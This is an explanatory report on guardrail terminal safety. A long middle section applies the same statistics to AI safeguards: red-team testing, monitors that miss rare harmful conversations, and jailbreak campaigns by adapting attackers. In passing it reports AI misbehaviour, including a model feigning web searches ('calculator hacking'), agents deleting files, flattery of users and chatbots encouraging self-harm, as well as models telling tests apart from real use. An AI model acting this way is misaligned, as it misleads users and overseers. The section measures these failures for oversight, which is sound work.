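The ten-state trial produced nine evaluations. Connecticut and New Hampshire both studied hardware with so few installations that they began looking for ways to extend their findings. The obvious remedy is to combine results from several states, which the shared method makes easier.

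Eight states, including Tennessee, have since joined a larger study, the Transportation Pooled Fund Program's *In-Service Performance Evaluation (ISPE) of Roadway Safety Features*. They have committed $780,000, and the contract was due to end on 30 September 2026. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Transportation Pooled Fund Program Quarterly Progress Report* listed the work as 40 per cent complete at the end of 2025, with no significant results for the quarter. Reports on Illinois and Arizona had gone to approval meetings, and drafts on Iowa, Massachusetts and Alabama were under review. All five carry the national method's code for longitudinal barriers, the long stretches of rail between the terminals, so they probably don't compare terminals.

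Combining states increases the number of crashes but does not remove errors that the states share. If every state's records omit minor crashes and half the states misidentify the hardware, a larger sample will give a narrower confidence interval around the wrong rate. Differences between states can also mislead. In Wisconsin, police recorded a death or incapacitating injury in about 10 per cent of the crashes studied, while Washington's rate of death or serious injury was about 3 per cent. If one terminal is common in Wisconsin and another in Washington, adding up the crashes would make the Wisconsin terminal look worse even if the two were equally safe. The analyst should compare terminals within each state first and then combine the differences.

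## How rare failures of AI safeguards can be detected

The developer of a hosted model can search millions of conversations, while states record only a few hundred crashes for each guardrail terminal. But harmful conversations may be far rarer than severe crashes, and a user who gets dangerous help has no reason to report it. Four statistical methods suit such failures: an upper bound on the failure rate calculated from tests that found no failures, audits of live use, a search for unusual patterns in reports, and monitoring that allows repeated checks. The worked examples below are invented unless a source is named.

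### The bound from clean tests

Suppose a safeguard has the same probability *p* of failing on each of *n* independent tests. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, the tester sets that chance to 5 per cent and solves for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This approximation of the 95 per cent upper limit is known as the rule of three. The same method works for other confidence levels. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the formula to systems trained by trial and error, where about 45 runs without a failure are enough for 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent.

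In an invented example, a developer sends 10,000 harmful requests and the safeguard blocks every one. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3 in 10,000, so the result is compatible with about 300 failures in a million attempts. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but 10,000 tests are too few to establish that. The developer would need 3 million tests without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million.

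Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can make a side effect look more common than it is, because the upper limit it gives depends only on the size of the trial. Likewise, a small test set gives even a perfect AI safeguard a high upper limit on its failure rate.

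*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to public sets of harmful prompts. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts, so a clean result puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.57 per cent, or one in 174. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts would still get a clean result 59 per cent of the time. A model that fails half as often would get one about 77 per cent of the time, so a clean result does little to tell the two apart.

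Common failures are much easier to rule out. A model that fails on one prompt in a hundred has less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure. Kaur concludes that existing test sets are adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. That is a fair defence of small tests, provided developers do not cite them as evidence about rare harms.

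Readers need to know *n* to calculate the limit. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. Even a published number can be hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes an OpenAI result based on repeated runs of a single task, and an Anthropic result that counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. It also warns that "0%" may not mean zero failures, since a developer may have rounded it down.

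### Linked tests and unrepresentative ones

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent. But testers often write many variations on one template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the rest. A rough correction is to divide the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of variations per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same template.

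If the 10,000 invented tests came from 400 templates with 25 variations each, and the correlation was 0.1, the divisor would be 3.4. The tests would count as about 2,900 independent ones, and the upper limit would rise from 300 failures in a million to about 1,000. Kaur recommends a fuller statistical model where the correlation is strong, because this correction is only approximate.

Sampling several answers to the same prompt causes a similar problem. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts given to Claude 2, an early model, had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Kaur could therefore calculate a range for the share of prompts that produce a harmful response, 0.33 to 3.09 per cent, but not for the share of responses that are harmful, which matters more to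 users.

A larger sample does not help if the tests differ from real use. Suppose the 10,000 tests leave out a kind of request that makes up 1 per cent of real attempts, and the safeguard fails on half of those requests. It would then fail 5,000 times in a million attempts, far above the limit of 300, even though the tester's arithmetic was correct. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly warns that statistical bounds for AI agents depend on assumptions "that audits do not test".

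Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But most of those users had no harmful intent, so the test prompts could still be close to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

How well a safeguard works can depend as much on the form of a conversation as on its subject. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) tested how six models responded to users in distress, judged by support workers' standards. The two Claude models met the standards in 68 to 97 per cent of conversations where the signs of distress came close together, but in 59 to 87 per cent where users revealed them gradually in ordinary conversations. A developer that tested only the first kind of conversation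 would have overestimated how well the safeguard works.

### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can reduce this mismatch by building tests from actual use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how they did this at OpenAI:

1. They take a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
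2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new ones.
4. The share of bad replies becomes a forecast of how often each kind will occur after release.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the results with the forecast.

The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 with a new model, the forecast got the direction right 84 per cent of the time. On the kinds that OpenAI's older set of difficult prompts also covered, the new method was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the older prompts.

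For GPT-5.4, the forecasts of actual rates were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix.

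The method makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. A detector based on GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9 per cent of the traditional tests, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It mistook about 5 per cent of real conversations for tests, and it classed simulated conversations as tests at no more than 2.6 times that rate.

The method is likely to miss very rare failures. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. The sample also omits users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, along with temporary chats, the Enterprise version of ChatGPT and the programming interface. Someone planning misuse could easily choose one of those, so the method is better suited to detecting the model's ordinary misbehaviour than deliberate attacks.

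Outsiders can try a weaker version with public conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. Forecasts this accurate can show roughly which failures are common, but they are too rough to check a developer's claim that it has halved the rate of one.

### Audits of live use

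After release, a developer can look for failures in the AI's conversations. Sidhu and colleagues describe filters that act during a conversation, slower classifiers that re-examine whatever the filters flag, and monitors that periodically review the stored logs.

When harmful conversations are rare, most flags will be false alarms even if the monitor is very accurate. Suppose that 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful, and that a monitor catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. These invented figures give:

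| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Only about one flag in 112 is correct. In general, if *θ* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are correct = *rθ* ÷ [*rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)]

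A second classifier can reduce the number of conversations reviewers must read. If it keeps 90 per cent of the correct flags and 2 per cent of the false ones, about 281 conversations remain, 81 of them harmful. A small team could read these in a few days. But the second classifier discards nine harmful conversations, so the number missed rises from 10 to 19.

The 10 conversations that the original monitor missed are much harder to find. Someone who read 2,000 unflagged conversations at random would have about a 1 in 500 chance of finding any of them. For a 95 per cent chance, they would need to read about 2.6 million.

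Reviewers can search more efficiently by starting with the conversations that came closest to being flagged. Suppose that 5 of the 10 misses are among the 10,000 most suspicious unflagged conversations. A reviewer who reads 2,000 of those at random will find one miss on average. Because each conversation had a one-in-five chance of being selected, finding one miss gives an estimate of five in that group. This estimate is very uncertain, since the reviewer has about a one-in-three chance of finding none.

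The monitor ranks the other five misses as safe, so this search cannot find them. Reading a further 2,000 of the remaining 9.98 million conversations would almost certainly turn up nothing. By the rule of three, finding nothing would still be compatible with about 15,000 harmful conversations. To find these misses, a developer needs a source of suspicion other than the monitor, such as a different model, a complaint or a police inquiry.

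*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of this kind that Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has run every day for more than a year. Pinterest estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. It samples popular and suspicious items more heavily but gives every item some chance of selection, and a language model labels the sample. Pinterest then divides each item's contribution by its probability of selection to remove the bias toward suspicious items. The results correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a company that relied on reports alone would get a different impression of how common violations are.

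Dobi and colleagues also give a formula that corrects for the labelling model's mistakes. If *L* is the share of items that the model labels as violations, the true share is:

*θ* = (*L* − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

In the invented audit, *L* is 0.1009 per cent, and the formula correctly gives 100 harmful conversations in 10 million. However, it works only if the developer knows *f* almost exactly. If the monitor's real false-alarm rate were 0.101 per cent but the developer believed it was 0.1 per cent, the formula would give about 211 harmful conversations instead of 100. For failures this rare, the developer has to read the flagged conversations rather than rely on the formula.

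Measuring how much a monitor misses is difficult even when researchers plan for it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes an attempt at this for a program that scans transcripts of AI agents' work. The researchers aimed to have people read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each set of tests. They struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of how many violations the program caught had wide confidence intervals.

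Privacy limits how many conversations anyone should read. Anthropic's Clio system groups similar Claude conversations and has Claude label each group. As Dai and colleagues explain, it is meant to find patterns of use that nobody thought to look for. Analysts can study the groups without reading every conversation, which makes Clio useful for noticing that a new kind of request has become common. But 10 harmful conversations in 10 million are unlikely to form their own group, especially if they look like ordinary programming or chemistry questions.

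### Unusual patterns in reports

User reports count failures but not total uses, so they can't give a failure rate. The side-effect reports that drug regulators receive have the same limitation. One way to work around it is disproportionality analysis, which compares reports with other reports. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) explains the method's uses and common mistakes.

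The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio. For an AI model, it compares the share of that model's reports that describe a particular failure with the corresponding share for all other models. Here is an invented set of reports about coding agents:

| | Deleted files | Other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 (*a*) | 970 (*b*) | 1,000 |
| All other models | 45 (*c*) | 8,955 (*d*) | 9,000 |

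The ratio is [*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* ÷ (*c* + *d*)], or 3 per cent divided by 0.5 per cent, which is 6. The share of reports that involve deleted files is therefore six times as large for Model A as for the others. Under a common convention in drug safety, a combination deserves attention if it has at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts differ from those expected by chance, and here it is about 72.

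The ratio doesn't show that Model A deletes files six times as often, because its users may give it access to more files or have fewer other complaints. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using these ratios to estimate risks or rank drugs, and say that specialists should read the individual reports before drawing conclusions about cause. The same caution should apply to AI models.

Publicity can distort the ratio in either direction. Suppose a news story about Model A leads 60 more users to report files they lost months ago. The ratio rises from 6 to 17, although the model has not deleted anything new. Suppose instead that the story is about Model A flattering its users, and 3,000 people write in about that. Deleted files then make up only 30 of 4,000 reports, and the ratio drops to 1.5, below the usual threshold, even though the problem with deleted files is as bad as before.

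Analysts can reduce this distortion by calculating the ratio before and after the publicity, or by excluding reports about the publicised failure. Neither remedy is perfect, since a news story may also prompt people to report real problems they had ignored.

Publicity can affect counts taken from the news even more. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found 8 in 2024 and 77 in 2025. The counts alone don't show whether chatbots became more dangerous, more people turned to them for support, or journalists became more interested after the first stories.

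This method also misses any weakness that all models share. If every coding agent deleted files equally often, each would have a ratio of about 1, no matter how many files people lost.

### Checking repeatedly without more false alarms

A developer will want to check reports as they arrive rather than at the end of the year, but repeated checks increase the risk of a false alarm. Even if nothing is wrong, a developer that runs an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level on each week's new data has a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

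Sequential tests avoid this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole period of monitoring. One kind works like a series of bets against the assumption that all is well. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every report:

new score = old score × [1 + *λ*(*x* − *q*)]

Here *x* is 1 if the report describes the failure being monitored and 0 if it does not, *q* is the highest acceptable share of such reports, and *λ* is the size of the bet, which the monitor chooses before seeing the report. If the true share is no higher than *q*, the score does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often someone checks it.

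In an invented example, *q* is 20 per cent and *λ* is 1. Each report of deleted files multiplies the score by 1.8, and each other report multiplies it by 0.8. If every second report concerns deleted files, starting with the first, the score passes 20 at the fifteenth report and triggers the developer's alarm.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, used a more refined version, which adjusts the bets as it goes, to monitor American reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination in 29 groups defined by age and sex. To limit the overall chance of a false alarm to 10 per cent, they set the threshold for each group at a score of 290. The test looked for groups whose share of reports was more than twice their share of vaccinations. Men aged 18 to 29 crossed the threshold on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports.

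The researchers were replaying old data and already knew which side effect to look for. Doctors had noticed the first cases without a statistical test. Dai and colleagues put the reports in 100 random orders, and in about 80 of them the test raised an alarm by the hundredth report, so the early detection does not seem to have been due to a lucky ordering.

A sequential test accounts for chance but not for biased reporting. Dai and colleagues allow for some bias by showing that if a group has *β* times its expected share of reports, and its members are at most *b* times as likely as the average person to report a harm when one occurs, the group's true risk is at least *β* ÷ *b* times the average. If an AI model had twice its expected share of reports, but publicity had made its users twice as likely to report a harm, that minimum would be 1 times the average, so the reports would not be evidence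 of extra risk.

The test is also slow to detect a problem that begins after a long quiet period. In the example with deleted files, 20 reports about other matters would lower the score to about 0.01. If the model then began to delete files, the alarm would come after 39 more reports instead of 15. Starting a new test with each version of the model avoids much of this delay, but each new test adds another chance of a false alarm.

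Testers can use the same idea before release. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a running upper limit on the chance that the next test will reveal a failure nobody has seen yet. Testers can check this limit as often as they like and stop testing once it falls below a threshold they chose in advance. The limit holds only for inputs drawn independently from the same source as the tests, so it offers little protection against people who look for inputs the testers did not try.

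### Attackers who adapt

All four methods become less reliable when people learn from each other's attempts. In the first example, the safeguard passed 10,000 tests, which put the limit at about 300 failures in a million attempts. Suppose one person then finds a technique that works half the time and posts it online, and 2,000 others each try it once over a few days. The safeguard would fail about 1,000 times. The limit was correct for attempts like those in the tests, but the new attempts are different and all use the same technique.

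Linked failures also make quiet periods misleading. If failures were independent, a thousand a year would occur fairly steadily, at about 20 a week. When they depend on a shared technique, there may be none for months and then hundreds at once. A developer that sees no failures for months therefore has weaker evidence that its safeguard is reliable than the number of conversations suggests.

One remedy for reports is to count people instead of messages, so that one user who files 40 complaints does not look like 40 users. Links between failures can even help live audits, because once reviewers find one harmful conversation, they can search the same account and others that used similar wording, where further failures are much more likely than in a random sample.

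Attempts by a skilled attacker need to be counted differently in testing. An expert who sends a hundred requests, adjusting each based on the last answer, has made one attempt on the safeguard. Kaur calls this one campaign, and counts a second only when someone starts again without knowledge of the first.

A failed attack campaign can still be strong evidence that a model is acceptable if the attacker breaks weak safeguards much more often than strong ones. In Kaur's illustrative example, a campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If unsafe models failed on one prompt in a thousand and acceptable ones half as often, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much. But if the campaign also succeeded against 85 per cent of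 acceptable models, its failure would cut the odds by only a third.

A developer can test how good its attackers are by having them attack a model it knows to be unsafe. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how often the attackers succeed.

Bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, attract attackers who adapt and who may think of attacks the developer's staff did not. A successful claim proves that a weakness exists, but an absence of claims is hard to interpret unless the developer publishes how many people tried, for how long and for what reward. A small prize, for example, may have attracted few skilled people. Dai and colleagues note that bounty programmes usually fix each fault separately and do not look for patterns across reports.

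Repeated covert tests could fill some of these gaps. GAO covertly tested each chatbot only once. If an auditor ran 20 independent campaigns against one chatbot and none succeeded, the upper limit on the success rate would still be about 14 per cent. That is a high limit for a dangerous failure, but repeating the campaigns after each major update could reveal that a safeguard had become much worse.

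Covert tests can also measure how often the developer's monitor misses harmful conversations, since the auditor knows which conversations were harmful. If the monitor flagged 45 of 50 planted conversations, its true detection rate would probably be between 78 and 97 per cent. The auditor would have to keep inventing new approaches, because a monitor that catches every technique the auditor knows may still miss new ones that attackers discover.

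## How guardrail approvals were reopened

Road authorities could respond to the doubts about the ET-Plus and the X-LITE by repeating the crash tests, changing the standard, ending purchases of the terminals, removing those already installed, or withdrawing the federal letters. No single body could do all of these. FHWA could withdraw a letter, but the states owned the terminals and decided whether to buy or keep them.

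| Response | ET-Plus | X-LITE |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the tests | FHWA asked for eight, and Virginia ran six of its own | FHWA only reread the original test reports |
| Change the standard | AASHTO and FHWA set dates for new terminals to meet MASH | The same dates applied |
| Stop new purchases | Virginia, Minnesota and other states | At least 23 states |
| Remove installed terminals | Virginia, on fast roads first | Tennessee, Virginia, Florida and others |
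| Withdraw the letter | FHWA kept it in force | FHWA kept it in force |

A state that stops buying a terminal only has to pick another from its list. Removing installed terminals costs far more because crews have to visit every site, and withdrawing a letter affects all the states at once. It makes sense to ask for more evidence before removing terminals or withdrawing a letter, but nobody had settled how much.

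### Eight new tests of the ET-Plus

The day after a jury found against Trinity in October 2014, the Federal Highway Administration asked the company to arrange new crash tests of the four-inch ET-Plus at an independent laboratory. The agency's *Retesting of the ET-Plus* gives the aim as to "reset" the baseline and make sure the terminal met Report 350.

Southwest Research Institute ran the tests between 10 December 2014 and 27 January 2015, four at a rail height of 27¾ inches and four at 31. In both sets, a small car and a pickup each hit the end of the terminal at about 62 miles an hour, once straight on and once at 15 degrees. FHWA had not asked for the straight-on pickup test in 2005.

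FHWA arranged the tests with some care. The terminals came from the stock of California's transportation department. Clay Gabler, an injury specialist at Virginia Tech, inspected the laboratory, and engineers from at least eight states attended. The laboratory, FHWA and Gabler judged the results separately, and all three found that the terminals passed all eight tests. In *Full-Scale Crash Evaluations of the ET Plus End Terminal*, the laboratory's report on the first four tests, Ferren (2015) cautions that the results "apply only to the specific samples tested", so FHWA also had engineers measure terminals on the road.

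The last test was controversial. The small car hit the terminal off-centre, spun, and struck a bend in the rail, which pushed the driver's door inwards by 6.75 inches. Report 350 forbids damage to the passenger compartment that could cause "serious injury", but does not define the term. The Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA's) *Full Scale Crash Testing of the ET-Plus 31-inch Guardrail Terminal* (2015) explains that the agency defined it using a level on a standard medical scale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration then searched 17 years of crash records for similar damage to the lower part of the door. Based on these cases, the driver's estimated risk of a serious lower-leg injury was 0.3 per cent, so FHWA called the test a pass.

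Sean Kane, president of the non-profit The Safety Institute, wrote to FHWA that the test "is clearly a fail" (Claims Journal, 2015). Senator Richard Blumenthal called the video "hideously shocking" and wanted more testing, according to an ABC News report carried by East Idaho News.

Safety Research & Strategies (2015), a consultancy that campaigned against the ET-Plus, objected more specifically that records of ordinary collisions could understate the danger, because a narrow object such as a rail concentrates its force while another car spreads it across a door. This is a good reason to distrust the 0.3 per cent figure, but it does less to undermine Gabler's conclusion that serious injury was unlikely, because he relied mainly on criteria from side-impact crash tests. The pass was defensible, but it depended on a definition that FHWA had to choose after seeing the damage.

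### Why the same tests could not settle the complaint

Before the first crash test, Dean Sicking, who had worked on the ET-2000, and Harman's lawyers urged FHWA to reproduce the way the terminal had failed on the road, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *FHWA Pulls a NHTSA on Guardrails*. FHWA did not run such a test.

There were two complaints about the ET-Plus. The first was that the four-inch version had never been properly shown to meet Report 350. New Report 350 tests were the right way to check that, and a failure would have settled the question. The second was that the terminal speared cars in crashes that Report 350 leaves out. A terminal that works at 0 and 15 degrees but fails at 5 would pass all eight tests, and so would one that works at every angle, so the tests can't distinguish between them, even if repeated.

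The joint crash review later found weaknesses of this kind. They occurred in conditions "not directly addressed" by the Report 350 test matrix, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *FHWA and AASHTO Release Findings on Guardrail Terminal Crash Analysis* (2015).

Virginia tried testing outside that matrix. It considered the federal testing "insufficient" and spent about $250,000 on its own tests, NBC San Diego reported. The state ran six tests in California in September and October 2015. Four followed the usual Report 350 set-ups, and in the other two a pickup and a small car hit the terminal at 5 degrees. ENR's *VDOT to Replace Some Controversial Guardrail Terminals* reports that the ET-Plus passed the four usual tests and handled the small car at 5 degrees, but that the pickup overturned. Virginia's chief engineer, Garrett Moore, said the state had picked the angle to find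 where the terminal becomes vulnerable, but admitted that "some of our testing was guesswork".

The Texas A&M Transportation Institute (2015), which designed the ET-Plus, replied that results from outside Report 350 were "meaningless". It also listed faults in the way Virginia had run the tests:

- The posts stood in soft soil that did not meet the standard.
- The pickups lacked their tailgates, exhausts and fuel tanks, which changed their weight and balance.
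- The instruments sat on thin sheet metal, where vibration can distort the readings.
- The pickup in the disputed test had already passed the terminal safely. It rolled over after hitting the back of the guardrail more than 100 feet farther on.

Some of these faults could have affected the result. The last is important for judging the terminal alone, but it matters less to a driver, because a terminal that lets a truck through at a shallow angle may well send it into the back of the same guardrail. "Meaningless" is too strong, because Virginia was testing a kind of crash that the profession had already taken seriously enough to add to MASH.

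The institute's stronger argument was that Virginia tested only the ET-Plus. Without testing a rival terminal in the same soil with the same truck, nobody could tell whether the ET-Plus was unusually bad at 5 degrees or whether most terminals would have performed as badly. Moore said the state was discussing such tests with other manufacturers but had scheduled none. Both sides had a stake in the result, since the institute was defending its own design and Virginia was suing Trinity.

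### States that suspended or removed the ET-Plus

States acted before these arguments were settled. Missouri, Nevada and Massachusetts had dropped the ET-Plus from their lists before Virginia did so in October 2014, according to ENR. Virginia then became the first state to announce that it would also remove installed terminals. It said it was doing so because Trinity had missed a deadline for crash-testing the modified version, Claims Journal (2014) reported. Trinity suspended sales while it awaited the federal results, and at one point in 2015 no state was installing the terminal, according to Roads & Bridges.

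A state can reverse a suspension, as Minnesota did with the ET-Plus. The Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Approved/Qualified Products* shows that the suspension lasted from 28 October 2014 to 12 February 2016. The state lifted it eleven months after FHWA announced the last retest results and five months after the crash review came out. The ET-Plus is still on the state's list, but only for maintenance, because new installations and full replacements must now meet MASH.

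Virginia settled on a partial removal. It planned to start in November 2016 with interstates and other fast roads, because the terminal seemed to perform adequately below 45 miles an hour. Moore estimated that replacing every ET-Plus in the state would cost up to $100 million. ENR reported that up to 15,000 were installed, while *Virginia to remove embattled guardrail system from roadways* reported roughly 11,000, so the state may not have known exactly how many it had. At the time, the only MASH terminal with a federal letter was another Trinity product, which Moore said he had no qualms about buying.

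### FHWA keeps the X-LITE's letter

Alicandri's memorandum of 3 May 2017 on the X-LITE relied on a new reading of the old test reports, the 200-plus crashes in the four-state pilot, and a survey of the states. FHWA did not ask for new crash tests. The survey found that the terminal was on 33 states' approved lists and installed in 29. Six states had already dropped it, and those that gave a reason said they were moving to MASH products. Three states had concerns about the terminal, including its quality and how hard it was to build.

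FHWA concluded that the crash data did not show the X-LITE to be unsafe and left its eligibility letter in force. It posted Tennessee's letter of complaint on its website and promised to post others, so states could see each other's concerns before deciding what to buy.

The states responded differently. Minnesota dropped the X-LITE on 8 May, five days after the memorandum. NBC Washington's *West Virginia Will No Longer Use Controversial Guardrails* later reported that 23 states had stopped approving it since 2016, and that nine of them were also removing installed ones. Virginia was replacing fewer than 500, on roads with speed limits of 55 miles an hour or more. West Virginia left more than 900 in place. Maryland at first left about 990 in place, but NBC Washington later reported that the state was working to remove them all by the end of February 2020. Texas had about 4,200 and expected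 replacement to take years, according to NBC Washington.

Tennessee went furthest. In March 2017 it decided to remove the X-LITEs already installed, according to WBBJ's *Dangerous guardrails*. 3B Media News reported in *Controversial X-Lite Guardrails Nearly Removed in Tennessee* (2018) that the state had removed 1,951 by July 2018 and had slightly more than 30 left.

### Who should have to prove what

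FHWA and Tennessee largely agreed on the facts. They differed over what should happen while the evidence was incomplete. Neither FHWA nor Lindsay set out a formal argument for leaving the letter alone, but the reasons they gave amount to this one:

1. The X-LITE passed the required crash tests.
2. A terminal that has passed deserves a presumption that it is safe.
3. Evidence from the road has not overturned that presumption.
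4. Until it does, the approval should stand.

Steve Eimers challenged the first premise. He told WBIR that a company owned by Lindsay had run the original tests, and he called that a conflict of interest. FHWA's expert found no notable concerns in the test report, but an expert who only reads a report is unlikely to notice a problem that the laboratory left out of it. Still, nobody has produced evidence that the laboratory got a result wrong. The premise holds, with the qualification that FHWA had waived five of the tests.

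The second premise is reasonable for crashes like those in the laboratory, but the presumption should weaken as crashes become less like the tests. Tennessee complained about impacts above the test speed, and a pass at 62 miles an hour is only weak evidence about a crash at 75.

On the third, FHWA was right that the crash ratios showed no problem, but there were too few crashes to give much evidence for or against one. Tennessee relied instead on the wrecked terminals, which show how the X-LITE can fail but not how often.

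The two sides' main disagreement is over the fourth premise, which Florida rejected outright. The state had 146 X-LITEs and no bad experience with any of them, yet it decided to replace them all at an estimated cost of $730,000. According to News4Jax, it had raised its concerns with Lindsay and did not think the reply adequately addressed them. In effect, Florida expected the manufacturer to justify keeping the terminal on the road.

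Florida's rule has some merit, because the manufacturer knows the product best and can pay for another crash test far more easily than a bereaved family can. The rule also doesn't require anyone to die before the state acts. But no manufacturer can prove that a terminal is safe in every crash, so a state that demands enough reassurance could reject anything on the market. A competitor could exploit such a rule by raising doubts and then offering to sell the replacement, much as Harman's company hoped to profit from a recall of the ET-Plus.

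A better rule would make the evidence needed depend on the response being considered. A credible account of how a terminal fails, backed by a few well-documented crashes, seems enough reason to stop buying it if a comparable one is available. Removing installed terminals should require some reason to think the replacements will do better, and the cost should be in proportion to the risk. Many states roughly followed this rule with the X-LITE, since more stopped buying it than removed it.

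Withdrawing the X-LITE's eligibility letter would have changed little legally, but Tennessee lawmakers asked FHWA to revoke it, arguing that the letter's existence implied certification, as 3B Media News' *State Lawmakers Asking for Guardrail System Eligibility Letter to Be Revoked* reported. FHWA had reserved the right to withdraw the letter over safety problems in service, but had never said how many failures, or what failure rate, would be enough. Eimers and the states therefore could not know what they needed to show.

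### What removal has to achieve

According to Insurance Journal (2017), Tennessee expected to replace at least 1,700 X-LITEs, at a cost that could top $3.6 million. That is about $2,100 each. Whether replacing them was worth the money depends partly on how much a government should pay to prevent a death.

American transport officials use a figure called the value of a statistical life. It comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk, and it doesn't put a price on any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. That is the current value in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates yearly. The calculation for Tennessee is:

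$3.6 million ÷ $14.2 million ≈ 0.25 deaths

The $3.6 million replacement cost was in 2017 prices, and the department valued preventing a death at $10.2 million that year. Replacement would therefore pay for itself if it had about a 0.35 chance, or roughly one in three, of preventing a single death. Without matching the price years, the figure would be one in four.

Both figures are low compared with what had happened in Tennessee, where four people died in crashes with X-LITEs in 2016. That may have been an unusually bad year. If the long-run average was only a tenth as high, or four deaths in ten years, the new terminals would have to prevent about 9 per cent of those deaths to justify the cost. No study of crashes on the road could detect a difference that small.

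The calculation assumes that the replacement is safer, which nobody knew for certain. A new terminal that was 9 per cent worse than the X-LITE would add as many deaths as Tennessee needed to prevent. The state had recently faced this problem when it was installing X-LITEs to replace the ET-Plus, which it considered hazardous. This time it chose MASH terminals, according to *TDOT working to remove X-Lite guardrails by June 2018*. They had passed a newer standard but had much less of a record on the road.

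The calculation can include this uncertainty. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that the new terminals prevent one death and a 25 per cent chance that they cause an extra one. On average they prevent 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 deaths, which is enough to justify replacement. If the chances are 60 and 40 per cent, the average falls to 0.2, and replacement is not worth the cost on either valuation. Tennessee had seen rails go through cars and had reason to be more confident than that, but the decision depended on how well the new terminals would work as well as on the old ones' failures.

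The calculation leaves out serious injuries, which would strengthen the case for replacement, and the danger to crews working beside traffic, which would weaken it. It also doesn't show that replacement was the best use of $3.6 million, since a state might save more lives by spending the money on fixing a dangerous junction.

The same arithmetic makes a weaker case for replacing every ET-Plus in Virginia. At the 2015 value of $9.6 million per death prevented, a $100 million programme would have to prevent about ten deaths to justify its cost. Nationwide, collisions with guardrail ends of every type killed an average of 63 people a year from 2009 to 2013. It was sensible to start with the fast roads, where crashes are more severe, because that offered more of the benefit for less of the cost.

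### The verdict against Trinity and its reversal

Harman's case reached trial in July 2014, but the judge stopped it after four days, citing improper conduct by both sides. In October, a second jury decided that Trinity had defrauded the government. It put the loss at $175 million, matching the estimate by Harman's expert, who had subtracted the terminals' scrap value from the $218 million that Washington had reimbursed states for them. The law tripled the damages to $525 million. With $138 million in penalties for 16,771 false claims, the judgment came to $663 million.

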